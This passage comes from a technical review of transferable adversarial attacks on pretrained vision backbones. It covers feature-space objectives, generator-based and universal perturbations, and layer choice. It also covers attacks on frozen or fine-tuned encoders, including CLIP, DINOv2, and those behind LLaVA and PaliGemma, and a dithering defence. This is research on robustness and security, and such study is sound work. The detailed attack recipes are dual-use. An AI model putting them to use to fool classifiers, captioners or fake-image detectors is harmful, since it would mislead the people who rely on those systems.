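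*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* combines direction and distance at a middle layer. For each class and layer that the attacker cares about, a small network learns to estimate the probability p that the features belong to the class. The attack then maximises

p( t | fₖ(x′) ) + η · ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x)‖

where t is the class that the attacker wants and η is a small weight. The second term, which rewards any movement away from the original features, turned out to matter. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate and VGG-19 as target, both trained on ImageNet, it raised the targeted success rate from 15.5% to 29.0%. The method needs labelled training images, so it suits an attacker who knows the target's classes.

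A single image can also supply the direction. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose a "threat image" x_t and train a generator to change other images so that their features match those of x_t. The generator minimises

2 · ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

The first term pulls the two images' features together, and the second keeps the visible change small. Matching the features makes a targeted attack possible without a head, because any head gives the same answer for two images with identical features, whatever its classes are. For a linear head, an approximate match is enough if the remaining distance is smaller than the distance from the threat image's features to the nearest class boundary. The attacker cannot check this without the head, but a typical example of a class is probably a safer threat image than an ambiguous one.

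Lei and colleagues present this as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, though the basic idea is older. Abdelkader and colleagues had already described a 2018 attack that moved an image's features close to those of an image with a different label. Lei and colleagues tested their version on backbones trained on CIFAR-10, so their results do not show how well it would work with ImageNet features. Their attack needs no random start, because the original image's features already differ from the threat image's.

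### Flattening the features

Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes the objects in it harder to see. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, apply the same idea to features. Their attack minimises the standard deviation of all the values that one layer produces:

minimise Std( fₖ(x′) )

An earlier version, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), points out that the ideal result is a layer in which every value is the same. Later layers would then have nothing to distinguish one part of the image from another. The attack does not compare the changed image with the original, and the features of an ordinary image are not already uniform, so the gradient is not zero at the start and the algorithm begins from the original image without added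 noise.

Lu and colleagues support the method with a calculation for a linear head. Let a be the list of features and w_c the head's weights for the correct class. A small step that reduces the spread of a changes the score of class c by

Δy_c = −κ · Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a)

where κ is a positive number that depends on the size of the step, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the larger features tend to have the larger weights. Lu and colleagues argue that this will be so whenever the network recognises the image correctly, since the correct class must have a high score. The attack would then always lower that score, and the same would hold for a unit in an object detector that responds strongly to some pattern.

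The argument has two gaps. First, a class can have a high score without a positive covariance, for instance if its weights and the features are both large on average. Second, flattening the features doesn't always change a head's prediction. In the example with two features, head B gives all its weight to z₂, the smaller feature. Flattening moves the features from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.24, 0.24), which raises B's score slightly and changes neither head's prediction.

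Lowering the correct class's score is also not enough to change the answer if the other scores fall with it. As the features move in a straight line towards their average value, the correct class's margin over each other class changes linearly from its original value to its value for completely flat features. The answer can therefore change on the way only if the head would give flat features a different answer.

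The calculation applies to features that feed straight into a linear head. Lu and colleagues attack a middle layer with several nonlinear layers after it, so their measurements are more informative here. An image that flattens the features at conv3.3 of VGG-16 also distorts those at conv5.3, near the top of the network, and the damage carries over to other networks.

### Training a generator once

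All the attacks so far, except Lei and colleagues', solve a new optimisation problem for each image. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead train a generator G on ImageNet and then use it on any other images. In training, G receives an ImageNet photograph x and produces a changed version, which a clipping step brings within 10 steps (out of 255) of the original at every pixel. A fixed ImageNet network computes the features of both, and the training adjusts the generator's weights θ to make them as different as possible:

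minimise over θ: cos( fₖ(x′), fₖ(x) ), where x′ = clip( G_θ(x) )

The attacker now optimises the generator's weights, θ, instead of the pixels. One pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs, 16 at a time, gives about 80,000 updates to θ. Training needs no added noise, because an untrained generator does not reproduce its input, so the two sets of features differ from the beginning. After training, the attacker can discard the surrogate. Attacking a new image takes only one pass through the generator and the clipping step, with no gradients.

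To prepare the generator for images unlike ImageNet's, the random-normalisation variant changes the brightness and contrast of each training photograph and its perturbed version before they enter the surrogate:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Here μ and σ are the ImageNet mean and standard deviation for each colour, while μ′ is drawn at random from around 0.50 and σ′ from around 0.75. ImageNet networks normally begin by subtracting μ and dividing by σ, which cancels the outer part of the formula and leaves (x − μ′)/σ′. For a red value of 0.8, the network would normally receive about 1.38, but with μ′ = 0.50 and σ′ = 0.75 it receives 0.4. The generator therefore has to find changes that still disturb the features when the contrast is much lower than usual.

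Zhang, Li and colleagues note that random normalisation also brings the surrogate's preprocessing closer to that of the CIFAR-10 and house-number classifiers they attacked, which use 0.5 for both the mean and the standard deviation. This may explain some of the benefit. Ordinary augmentation, with random crops, flips and colour changes, helped the attack less and sometimes weakened it.

The attention variant changes which features count. A middle layer consists of C grids of values, called channels, each of which responds to a different pattern across the image. The attack adds up the channels at each position, takes the absolute value and divides by C:

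A(x) = | Σᵢ fₖ(x)ᵢ | / C

It then multiplies the features of both images by A(x) before computing the cosine. This gives more influence to positions where many channels respond strongly, which tend to lie on the main object, and less to a single channel that responds to the background. The weights come from the surrogate alone, so the attacker needs no labels for the object. The two variants did not always help each other. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, random normalisation weakened the network's response to the object, which made the attention weights less useful.

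Later generators keep this procedure but change the features they attack. *NAT* (2025) trains each generator against a single neuron in one layer of VGG-16, whereas earlier methods disturb the whole layer. It then tries up to 40 of these generators in turn, ordered by how well they fool a separate model. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses vision transformers trained without labels as surrogates. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues' older method, with VGG-19 as surrogate, still did better against small-image classifiers that resembled VGG.

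### Choosing a layer

If the target contains the same frozen backbone, the backbone's output is the natural choice, since the head receives nothing else. For other targets, most of these methods use a middle layer. Naseer and colleagues use conv3.3 of VGG-16, and Zhang, Li and colleagues use the pooling layer right after it. The usual explanation is that the last layers are too closely fitted to the surrogate's own classes. Wang and colleagues likewise say that intermediate features hold more information that different architectures share.

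Very early layers are less fitted to the classes, but an attack may not be able to change their features as much. Lu and colleagues compared layers of VGG-16 and found that flattening a middle layer, by reducing the standard deviation of its features, did the most damage to object detectors and to networks that label every pixel. The standard deviation also fell furthest in the middle layers. They infer that the pixel budget limits how much an attack can flatten the first layers, and that features in the last layers already vary too little to be flattened much further. The earlier version of their paper found the best transfer at conv3.3 in VGG-16 and at a layer in the third stage of ResNet-152.

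Zhang, Li and colleagues' appendix gives a more complicated picture. They trained generators against shallow, middle and deep layers of four ImageNet networks, then tested them on three groups of targets. Shallow and middle layers were generally better for targets trained on other kinds of image, and deep layers were better for other ImageNet networks. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, the following layers worked well:

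| Targets | Layer of ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| Classifiers for CIFAR-10, house numbers and similar datasets | Conv2_3 (shallow) |
| Classifiers for types of bird, car or aircraft | Conv3_8 (middle) |
| Other ImageNet classifiers | Conv5_3 (deep) |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that low-level features are more alike across domains than high-level ones. If so, using a middle layer is a compromise for an attacker who doesn't know what the target was trained on.

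The finding about ImageNet targets conflicts with *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, in which middle layers gave the strongest attacks even though every network had been trained on ImageNet. That paper's attack targeted a class, while the other study's was untargeted and used no labels, so the best layer may depend on the attack's objective as well as on the target network. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) uses a third kind of attack, which adds random noise to the surrogate's features while computing the perturbation. Shallow layers worked best for seven of its eight surrogates, and the first layer was best for all four convolutional networks. Noise in the first layers acts much like random changes to the image itself, so this result may not apply to attacks that push features away from their original values.

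Disrupting the features at one layer also does not guarantee that features at other layers are disrupted too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) trained a linear classifier on each of several layers of a network and attacked them one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but only partially at the others. An attack on a middle layer can therefore weaken before it reaches the head, even within the surrogate.

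An attacker without access to the target cannot run these comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared layers on the same domains that their attack is supposed to work without knowledge of, and *NAT* points out that their method needs separate models for tuning the layer at least once. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* found that, for each surrogate, success varied with depth in much the same way whichever network was the target, so an attacker could find the best layer using any spare model. But all those networks were trained on ImageNet, and the table above suggests that the best layer changes with the target's domain.

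Other methods choose the layer using surrogates alone. Lu and colleagues suggest the layer whose standard deviation falls most during the attack, though they base this only on VGG-16. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which attacks systems that combine images and language, uses several surrogate encoders at once. It computes the pixel gradient from each candidate layer and selects layers by how consistent their gradients are across the surrogates, while avoiding neighbouring layers that duplicate each other. Because its attack pulls features towards those of a chosen image, the gradients are already informative at the original image, so it can select layers before the first step.

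## How well does it work when the target keeps the same backbone frozen?

If the target uses the same frozen backbone as the attacker, the attacker can compute exactly the features the target's head will receive. In most tests, attacks on those features alone do nearly as much damage as attacks that also use the head. The main exceptions are depth estimation and tasks with only two possible answers.

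### Early results on CIFAR-10

Abdelkader and colleagues published two experiments in 2020, only one of which used a frozen backbone. The other tested whether ignoring the surrogate's head makes an attack less effective. The surrogate and target were ResNet-18 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The researchers compared ordinary PGD with their centroid attack, which replaces the head's class scores with distances from the centre of each class. The table gives the target's accuracy after 20 steps.

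| Budget | Centroid attack | PGD with the surrogate's head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% | 85.75% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% | 67.41% |
| 4/255 | 37.64% | 35.24% |
| 8/255 | 10.57% | 11.01% |

The two attacks were about equally strong at every budget. They differed by at most four percentage points when the target was a MobileNetV2 or an SENet-18, so the attacker does not need the head.

The second experiment also used no labels from the target's task. The target was a frozen ImageNet backbone with a new head for CIFAR-10, and the attack pushed each image towards another ImageNet class. After 80 steps at 8/255, the target's error was 66.19%, though random noise of the same magnitude alone caused about half of the increase in error.

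The surrogate and target may not have shared a backbone. The paper names ResNet-50 as the target but then describes the attack as using "the same pre-trained ResNet18 feature extractor". If the attacker used a ResNet-18 and the target was a ResNet-50, their weights were different and this was another test on a separately trained target. That might explain why the attack was so much weaker than later ones on frozen backbones. Another possible reason is that pushing an image towards a different ImageNet class moves its features in a direction that has little effect on the CIFAR-10 head's output.

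### Attacking many tasks through one backbone

Pulfer and colleagues ran a much broader test on 18 vision transformers with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights. All were trained without labels, 14 of them on ImageNet and the other four, from the DINOv2 family, on a larger collection that contains ImageNet. The researchers allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, but in most tests they also fixed the overall distortion at a level corresponding to a typical change of about 2.5/255.

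The next table compares attacks on the features with attacks that also use the head for a particular task. The results are for the smallest DINOv2 model, with separate heads for classifying photographs and for segmentation, which labels every pixel. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
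|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token only | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Patch features only | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Uses the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Uses the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Pulfer and colleagues define an attack's relative efficiency as the damage it does to a task divided by the damage done by an attack made for that task. The attack on patch features lowered the segmentation score by 69.8 points, compared with 72.2 for the attack made for segmentation, which gives a relative efficiency of 97%. For classification, its relative efficiency was 100%. Under the attack made for segmentation, the classifier still labeled 40.6% of images correctly. An attacker who doesn't know the task therefore loses very little by attacking the features, and does better than one who guesses the wrong task.

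In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), segmentation systems lost 74–84% of their performance under attack, regardless of how their backbones had been trained. The paper offers a different explanation, suggesting that the attacks mainly hit the segmentation module. But Pulfer and colleagues caused a similar loss without using the segmentation head, so the uniform loss across backbones does not show which part of the system failed.

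Only classification and segmentation shared the same perturbed images. For other tasks, Pulfer and colleagues applied the same method to different images and sometimes to different backbones:

- **Image retrieval.** With the smallest DINOv2 model, the score for finding photographs of the same Oxford building fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on easy queries. With the largest, it fell from 85.2 to 7.4.
- **Classification without a trained head.** CLIP, which learned to match images with text, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Its accuracy on an ImageNet test set fell from 55.95% to 0.03%.
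- **Captioning.** PaliGemma passes features from an image encoder called SigLIP to a language model. After an attack on SigLIP alone, a score for agreement with human captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token at the last of the small DINOv2 model's 12 layers, classification accuracy fell to 7.5%, but when they attacked it at the sixth layer, accuracy fell only to 91.1%. Attacks on the first few layers did more damage than attacks on the middle ones. The later layers seem to undo much of the disruption from the middle. After the attack on layer six, the final class token still had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original, compared with −0.8 after the attack on the last layer. The paper doesn't explain this, but the middle layers that often work best against other targets can be a poor choice against the same frozen backbone.

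Subtracting the average features before computing the cosine mattered less. It lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for one ImageNet backbone and by half a percentage point or less for the other three models tested.

### Which tasks suffer least, and why the head matters

When PaliGemma answers questions about images, the damage depends partly on how many answers are possible. The same attack lowered its accuracy from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions, from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on other questions.

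Most of the difference probably comes from guessing. A model that has lost all useful information about an image will still answer roughly half of yes/no questions correctly. If guessing gives 50% accuracy on those questions and zero on the others, the attack removed 43% of the accuracy above guessing on yes/no questions, 47% on number questions and 46% on the rest, so the three kinds of question look about equally vulnerable.

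The same thing happens with detectors of AI-generated images, which also choose between two answers. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, built detectors by training a small head on each of three frozen backbones. They tried several attacks at 8/255, each making more use of a head than the one before. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that each attack changed.

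| What the attack uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features only | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Features and one linear layer trained by the attacker | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Features and a fuller substitute head trained by the attacker | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The detector's real head | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The attack on features alone is the cosine attack from Arakelyan and colleagues' study of public backbones. It made the CLIP detector almost useless, even though it looks half as effective as an attack on the real head. Musso and colleagues also measured how often each detector scores a generated image higher than a real one. For the CLIP detector, the attack on features alone lowered this rate from 88% to 54%, where 50% is guessing. The attack with the substitute head lowered it to zero, so the detector consistently ranked real images as more likely to be fake than generated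 ones.

An attack on features can therefore destroy the information that a head needs without controlling which answer the head gives. Disrupted features will usually still lead to a wrong answer when there are many classes, but the direction of the shift matters more when there are only two. Musso and colleagues found that the attacker can learn the right direction by training their own head on labelled real and generated images. In the tests above, the attacker and detector used the same training images, which favours the attacker, though Musso and colleagues also report high success with different ones.

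Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lower figures to the stability of its features. That stability cannot be a general property of the model, because Pulfer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of DINOv2 classifiers to almost zero with less distortion. Pulfer and colleagues ran their attack for 50 steps, while Musso and colleagues ran theirs for 14, which may account for some of the difference.

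Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, give a condition under which a change in the features must reach the next part of a system. They consider LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch features through a linear layer W before they enter a language model. If an attack changes the features by Δz, the change after this layer satisfies

‖WΔz‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Δz‖

Here σ_min is the smallest factor by which W can scale the length of a feature change. If it is above zero, every change in the features also changes W's output. An ordinary classification head doesn't guarantee this. For example, a head that turns 2,048 features into ten class scores has at least 2,038 independent directions in which the features can move without affecting any score. Even for LLaVA, the formula guarantees only that the language model's input will change, and the model's answer may stay the same.

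The attack's success also depends on which of the backbone's features the rest of the model uses. LLaVA uses the patch features, not the class token. Mei and colleagues estimate that attacking the class token changes the language model's input by at most about a fifth as much as an equally large disturbance of the patch features. Their attack on the patch features, with perturbations of at most 4/255, lowered performance by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on question answering.

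For tasks that depend on the positions of objects, an attacker can also disrupt attention, the mechanism that sets how much each patch in a transformer draws on the others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared attacks on attention, on the final features, and on both. Against classifiers at 2/255, the attack on features succeeded more often (97.9%) than the attack on attention (86.4%). Against captioning at 8/255, the attack on attention lowered the caption score more, from 1.29 to 0.08, while the attack on features lowered it to 0.19.

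Silva and colleagues conclude that classification depends on an overall summary of the image, while captioning, segmentation and depth estimation depend more on spatial relationships. The kind of features attacked may also explain part of the gap, since Pulfer and colleagues damaged segmentation more by attacking the patch features than by attacking the class token.

Relative to an attack made for the task, the attack on attention was least effective on depth estimation. With the smallest DINOv2 model, it raised the error from 0.49 to 1.50, while an attack that used the depth head raised it to 2.60. By Pulfer and colleagues' measure, that is a relative efficiency of 48%, and the figure for the next larger model was 39%. However, a threefold increase in error is already severe. Depth error has no natural maximum, so an attacker with the head can keep increasing it long after the output has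 become useless.

### One perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvEncoder, which aims to find a single perturbation that works on any image and for any task. It trains a generator to disturb both the backbone's features and the fine texture of the images. The paper tests AdvEncoder on ResNet-18 backbones trained with 14 different methods, using a perturbation budget of 10/255.

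Across all the tests on ImageNet-pretrained backbones, the average success rate was about 74%, but it depended on the target's task. When the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 images, the average was 80% against CIFAR-10 classifiers but 57% against classifiers for STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Training the generator on ImageNet photographs instead raised the STL10 figure to 64%.

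These rates are well below what attacks on individual images achieve, even though the budget is larger. Zhou and colleagues give no results for random noise of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the damage required knowledge of the backbone. They do compare AdvEncoder with older universal perturbations. On STL10, across six backbones, AdvEncoder succeeded between 53% and 62% of the time, while the best-known older method succeeded between 42% and 49% of the time, even though it had access to a complete classifier.

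AdvEncoder can also produce a visible patch that covers 3% of the image. Its success rate, averaged over the tasks, was above 90% on every ImageNet-pretrained backbone tested. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can therefore use the same patch on most images.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Lei and colleagues make the target output a particular label by matching each image's features to those of a chosen threat image. Their main tests used ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker's images and the target's task both came from CIFAR-10, the target assigned the threat image's label to nearly every attacked image.

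The attack was less reliable when the attacker's images were of a different kind from the target's. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and a target that classified larger photographs of animals, the average success rate was 61%, with a range of 21% to 98% across backbones. The choice of threat image mattered less. On one backbone, nine other threat images picked at random gave average success rates between 84% and 100%.

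Lei and colleagues also replaced their generator with one fixed perturbation for all images. Average success against the animal classifiers fell from almost 100% to 9%, because each image needs its own perturbation to reach one particular point in feature space.

Lei and colleagues' test with CLIP is more relevant to today's systems. The attack succeeded 68% to 100% of the time across nine combinations of attacker's images and target task. But they don't give a numerical pixel budget, so it's hard to compare the strength of this attack with the others.

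Matching only the direction of the features was unreliable. For one backbone, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% when it minimised the ordinary distance between the two sets of features, but 0% when it used cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the features' overall size, which can affect a head's output.

### Does dithering stop these attacks?

Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an image weakens their perturbations, so a developer with a frozen backbone could weaken the attack by altering each image before the backbone processes it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested many such alterations at a perturbation budget of 3/255.

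A defence needs tests against more than one attack. Flipping the image horizontally, for example, restored DINOv2's retrieval score under PGD from 0.5 to 82.0, close to the normal 84.5. Under SIA, which randomly transforms blocks of the image while computing the gradients, flipping restored the score only to 4.0.

The most useful alteration was Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for printing pictures with few colours. It goes through the image one pixel at a time, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. This roughly preserves the average colour. The next table shows results for dithering with K = 3 followed by blurring, with the smallest DINOv2 model in the first four rows and PaliGemma in the last two. Lower is better for depth error, and higher is better for every other measure.

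| Task | Normal images, no defence | Normal images, defended | Under SIA, no defence | Under SIA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.9% | 90.8% | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| Segmentation | 79.3 | 72.1 | 21.3 | 64.6 |
| Retrieval | 84.5 | 77.1 | 0.6 | 71.7 |
| Depth error | 0.55 | 0.68 | 4.11 | 0.80 |
| Captioning | 24.9 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Questions other than yes/no and numbers | 77.1% | 66.9% | 32.7% | 61.7% |

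The defence's performance loss on normal images ranges from about 4 percentage points of classification accuracy to a quarter of the captioning score. The loss is smaller for larger backbones. With a DINOv2 model of about 300 million weights, dithering without blur lowered the retrieval score on normal images only from 88.9 to 88.6. Under attack, the score was 88.9 with the defence and almost zero without it.

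Much of the smaller model's robustness came from blurring. Blurring alone gave 69.7% accuracy under SIA, and adding dithering raised this by about ten points. Accuracy on normal images was 90.8% with or without dithering.

Belousov and colleagues then let the attacker prepare for the defence. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker rounded the image but computed the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. Accuracy fell by only another 2 points, to 77.3%.

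There are two reasons to doubt that 77.3% is close to the worst case. First, as Belousov and colleagues describe it, this attack includes the rounding but not the blur, though an attacker could easily compute gradients through a blur. Second, when the attacker rounded the image at every step, the attack nearly stopped working even on the undefended model, whose accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%. The attack's gradients may have been poor, in which case a better attack could do more damage to the defended model too.

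### Have newer backbones replaced ImageNet models?

Recent research on frozen backbones largely uses general-purpose vision models. Belousov and colleagues call them the "default building blocks in computer vision", and Silva and colleagues describe them as continuing a trend that began with ready-made ImageNet networks. They now appear in specialised systems. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses seven chest X-ray datasets to train a head of about 2.1 million weights on a frozen backbone of seven billion. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses DINOv2 features to find defects in manufactured objects.

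These papers do not count the backbones in commercial systems, so they don't show how many of those systems still use ImageNet models. Newer models can also have ImageNet in their training data, as DINOv2 does.

Newer backbones may make frozen targets more common. Belousov and colleagues point out that changing the weights of an image encoder inside a vision-language model can misalign its features with the language model. This gives developers a reason to keep the encoder frozen.

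But the attacker has to download the right backbone. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks seldom transferred from one of their 18 backbones to another, and saw no clear pattern in when they did. Transfer was more likely, but still inconsistent, between models of different sizes trained by the same method.

The choice of attack mattered a great deal with stronger perturbations (a typical change of about 6.4/255). The next table gives the accuracy of four backbones of the same size when the attacker has access only to iBOT, an ImageNet-pretrained model. All the attacks use only features.

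| Attack computed on iBOT | iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 5.1% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| SIA | 0.5% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

PGD almost completely defeated iBOT, the backbone the attacker held, but lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 5 points, while SIA lowered it by 51. DINOv2 was still the hardest of the three targets to fool. The other two, MSN and MAE, also had different weights from iBOT, but they were trained only on ImageNet.

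Silva and colleagues saw a similar drop. For 99.1% of images, their attack on one version of CLIP stopped it from ranking a correct caption first. The same attack succeeded only 6.4% of the time against another version of CLIP, built on a convolutional network.

AdvEncoder's universal perturbations are an exception, because they gain little from a matching backbone. Zhou and colleagues computed them on six ImageNet-pretrained backbones and tested each against traffic-sign classifiers built on all six. Success averaged about 70% when the backbones matched and 64% when they did not. The gap may be small because part of the method changes the image's texture directly, without using any backbone.

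## Does the weakness survive when the backbone is fine-tuned?

The weakness usually survives fine-tuning, but the attacker has to choose the attack more carefully. In the strongest tests, attacks computed on the original backbone still caused fully fine-tuned classifiers to misclassify about nine in ten images. Other attacks on the same models were much less effective.

### What fine-tuning changes

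An attack survives fine-tuning if the features still respond to the same pixel changes. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of four pixel values, with weights 3, −2, 1 and −1. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the feature by 7ε. Fine-tuning then changes the weights to 2.5, −2.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The old perturbation now raises the feature by 5.6ε, while the best perturbation for the new weights would raise it by 6.6ε. Every weight has changed and one has switched sign, but the old attack is still 85% as strong as the best one. If the new signs were independent of the old ones, as in an unrelated network, the old perturbation would have no effect on average.

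In a deep network the changes build up from layer to layer. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a product of one matrix per layer. For two layers it is J₂J₁, and if fine-tuning adds H₁ and H₂ to these matrices, it becomes

(J₂ + H₂)(J₁ + H₁) = J₂J₁ + J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁

The attacker doesn't know the last three terms. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) derive the general version and argue that these terms turn the attacker's gradient away from the best direction. An attack on the first layer's features involves only J₁, so only H₁ can misdirect it.

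Attacking early layers makes sense if fine-tuning changes them least. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) compared the weights of two ResNets and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning and found that higher layers changed more. Early features are the most general, so they need less change to suit a new task.

Some developers adapt a backbone without changing its original weights. LoRA adds a small trained correction to some of the network's weight matrices, and AdaptFormer adds small trained modules alongside its layers. Both methods change the features, so the attacker can't compute them exactly, but much of the original network stays the same.

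### What does the attacker need to know?

In 2025, Arakelyan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They adapted their 21 public backbones to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), a dataset of pet breeds and a dataset of flower species. The new heads had one or three layers. Each of the 352 models served as a target, and other models adapted from the same backbone served as surrogates. A surrogate could differ from the target in its dataset, the depth of its head, or whether training had changed the backbone. These differences represented what the attacker did not know about the target. This gave about 20,000 comparisons.

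Attack success fell furthest below the white-box level when the attacker was wrong about whether the developer had tuned the whole backbone. Being wrong about the dataset caused the second-largest drop, and the depth of the head mattered least.

However, knowing how the developer tuned the model may not help the attacker much. Fully tuned targets were much harder to fool, almost regardless of what the attacker knew about them. A statistical test by Arakelyan and colleagues also suggests this. It measures how strongly each factor affects the target's uncertainty under attack, meaning how evenly the target spreads its confidence over the classes. The test reports an F-statistic, which is larger when the effect is stronger.

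| Factor | F-statistic for the target's setting | F-statistic for the surrogate's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone tuned, or head only | 1,238.7 | 0.5 |
| Dataset | 1,184.1 | 5.0 |
| Depth of the head | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The developer's choices had a large effect, but the attacker's guesses about them had almost none. These results measure uncertainty rather than error, so they are only indirect evidence about success rates.

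An attacker who doesn't know how the target was tuned can use the untouched backbone and perturb the image to change the backbone's final features. Arakelyan and colleagues found that this attack beat attacks through nearly all the surrogates with heads and came close to white-box attacks, however the developer had tuned the target. This is probably because an attack through a head is partly fitted to the surrogate's task, which may differ from the target's.

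They also say that the backbone attack beats "strong" black-box attacks, but their evidence is weak. They compared it with the Square attack, a random search that depends on querying the target, and allowed Square only 10 queries per image. In their own review of earlier work, they say such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000.

An experiment by Arakelyan and colleagues, which used a single ResNet-50, shows that details of the target's training add little for an attacker who already has the backbone. They conclude that having the backbone's weights is at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. That conclusion is less general than it sounds, because the surrogates of the attacker who knew the training details came from the same backbone as the targets.

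The appendix gives the average transfer success for each backbone and dataset. SwAV, SimCLR and DINO are methods of training without labels, and colourisation trains a network to predict the colours of a grey photograph.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SwAV (800 epochs) | 50.2% | 67.9% | 27.7% | 45.3% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.6% | 65.9% | 30.3% | 44.1% |
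| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.4% | 85.1% | 26.6% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50, colourisation (ImageNet-1K) | 89.9% | 98.1% | 24.9% | 50.1% |
| Average of the 16 backbones not trained by colourisation | 54.3% | 74.2% | 30.0% | 46.5% |

The paper doesn't report clean accuracy beside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the attack. The colourisation backbones look the most vulnerable on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but those targets may simply have been poor classifiers, since random guessing would also give 90% and 99% error. That explanation doesn't fit the flowers, where these backbones show about 25% error and guessing among 102 species would give 99%. The paper doesn't explain why three of them have exactly the same figure, 24.91%. The averages also combine fully tuned and frozen targets, so they can't show how much protection full tuning gives.

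### Does sharing an ancestor make the difference?

Two models might be vulnerable to the same images because one was fine-tuned from the other, or only because they learned similar tasks. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) separated these explanations in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* by keeping the tasks fixed and varying whether the target was fine-tuned from the surrogate. In one experiment, the surrogate classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and the target classified those from USPS. They attacked only images that the target had classified correctly, using FGSM with a perturbation budget of about 16/255.

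| Relationship between the models | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Trained independently | above 80% |
| Both fine-tuned from a network for house numbers | 70.6% |
| Target fine-tuned from the surrogate | 17.5% |

The target had only 74 training images, so fine-tuning may have left it close to the surrogate. Starting both models from the same pretrained network also helped the attacker when that network was trained on downscaled ImageNet photographs, but not when it was trained on handwritten digits and both models classified coloured digits.

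Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared two models on each of several tasks, one trained from scratch and one fully fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. They computed a universal perturbation on the original ImageNet network, and it clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the ones trained from scratch. Both models learned the task from the same images, so the difference must come from the pretraining.

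They also attacked each ResNet-18 model with PGD using the model's own weights. This measures how fragile a model is, but not whether attacks transfer to it. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Task | Trained from scratch | New head on a frozen backbone | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| Cars | 74.5% → 53.6% | 41.9% → 0.1% | 81.3% → 18.6% |
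| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, pretraining barely improved clean accuracy but made the model far more vulnerable to attack. However, the perturbation budget was tiny, apparently half of one of the 255 steps in pixel value, which is too small to save in an ordinary image file. At four times that budget, the accuracy of the models trained from scratch for these three tasks also fell below 7%. Avoiding pretraining therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has the target's weights.

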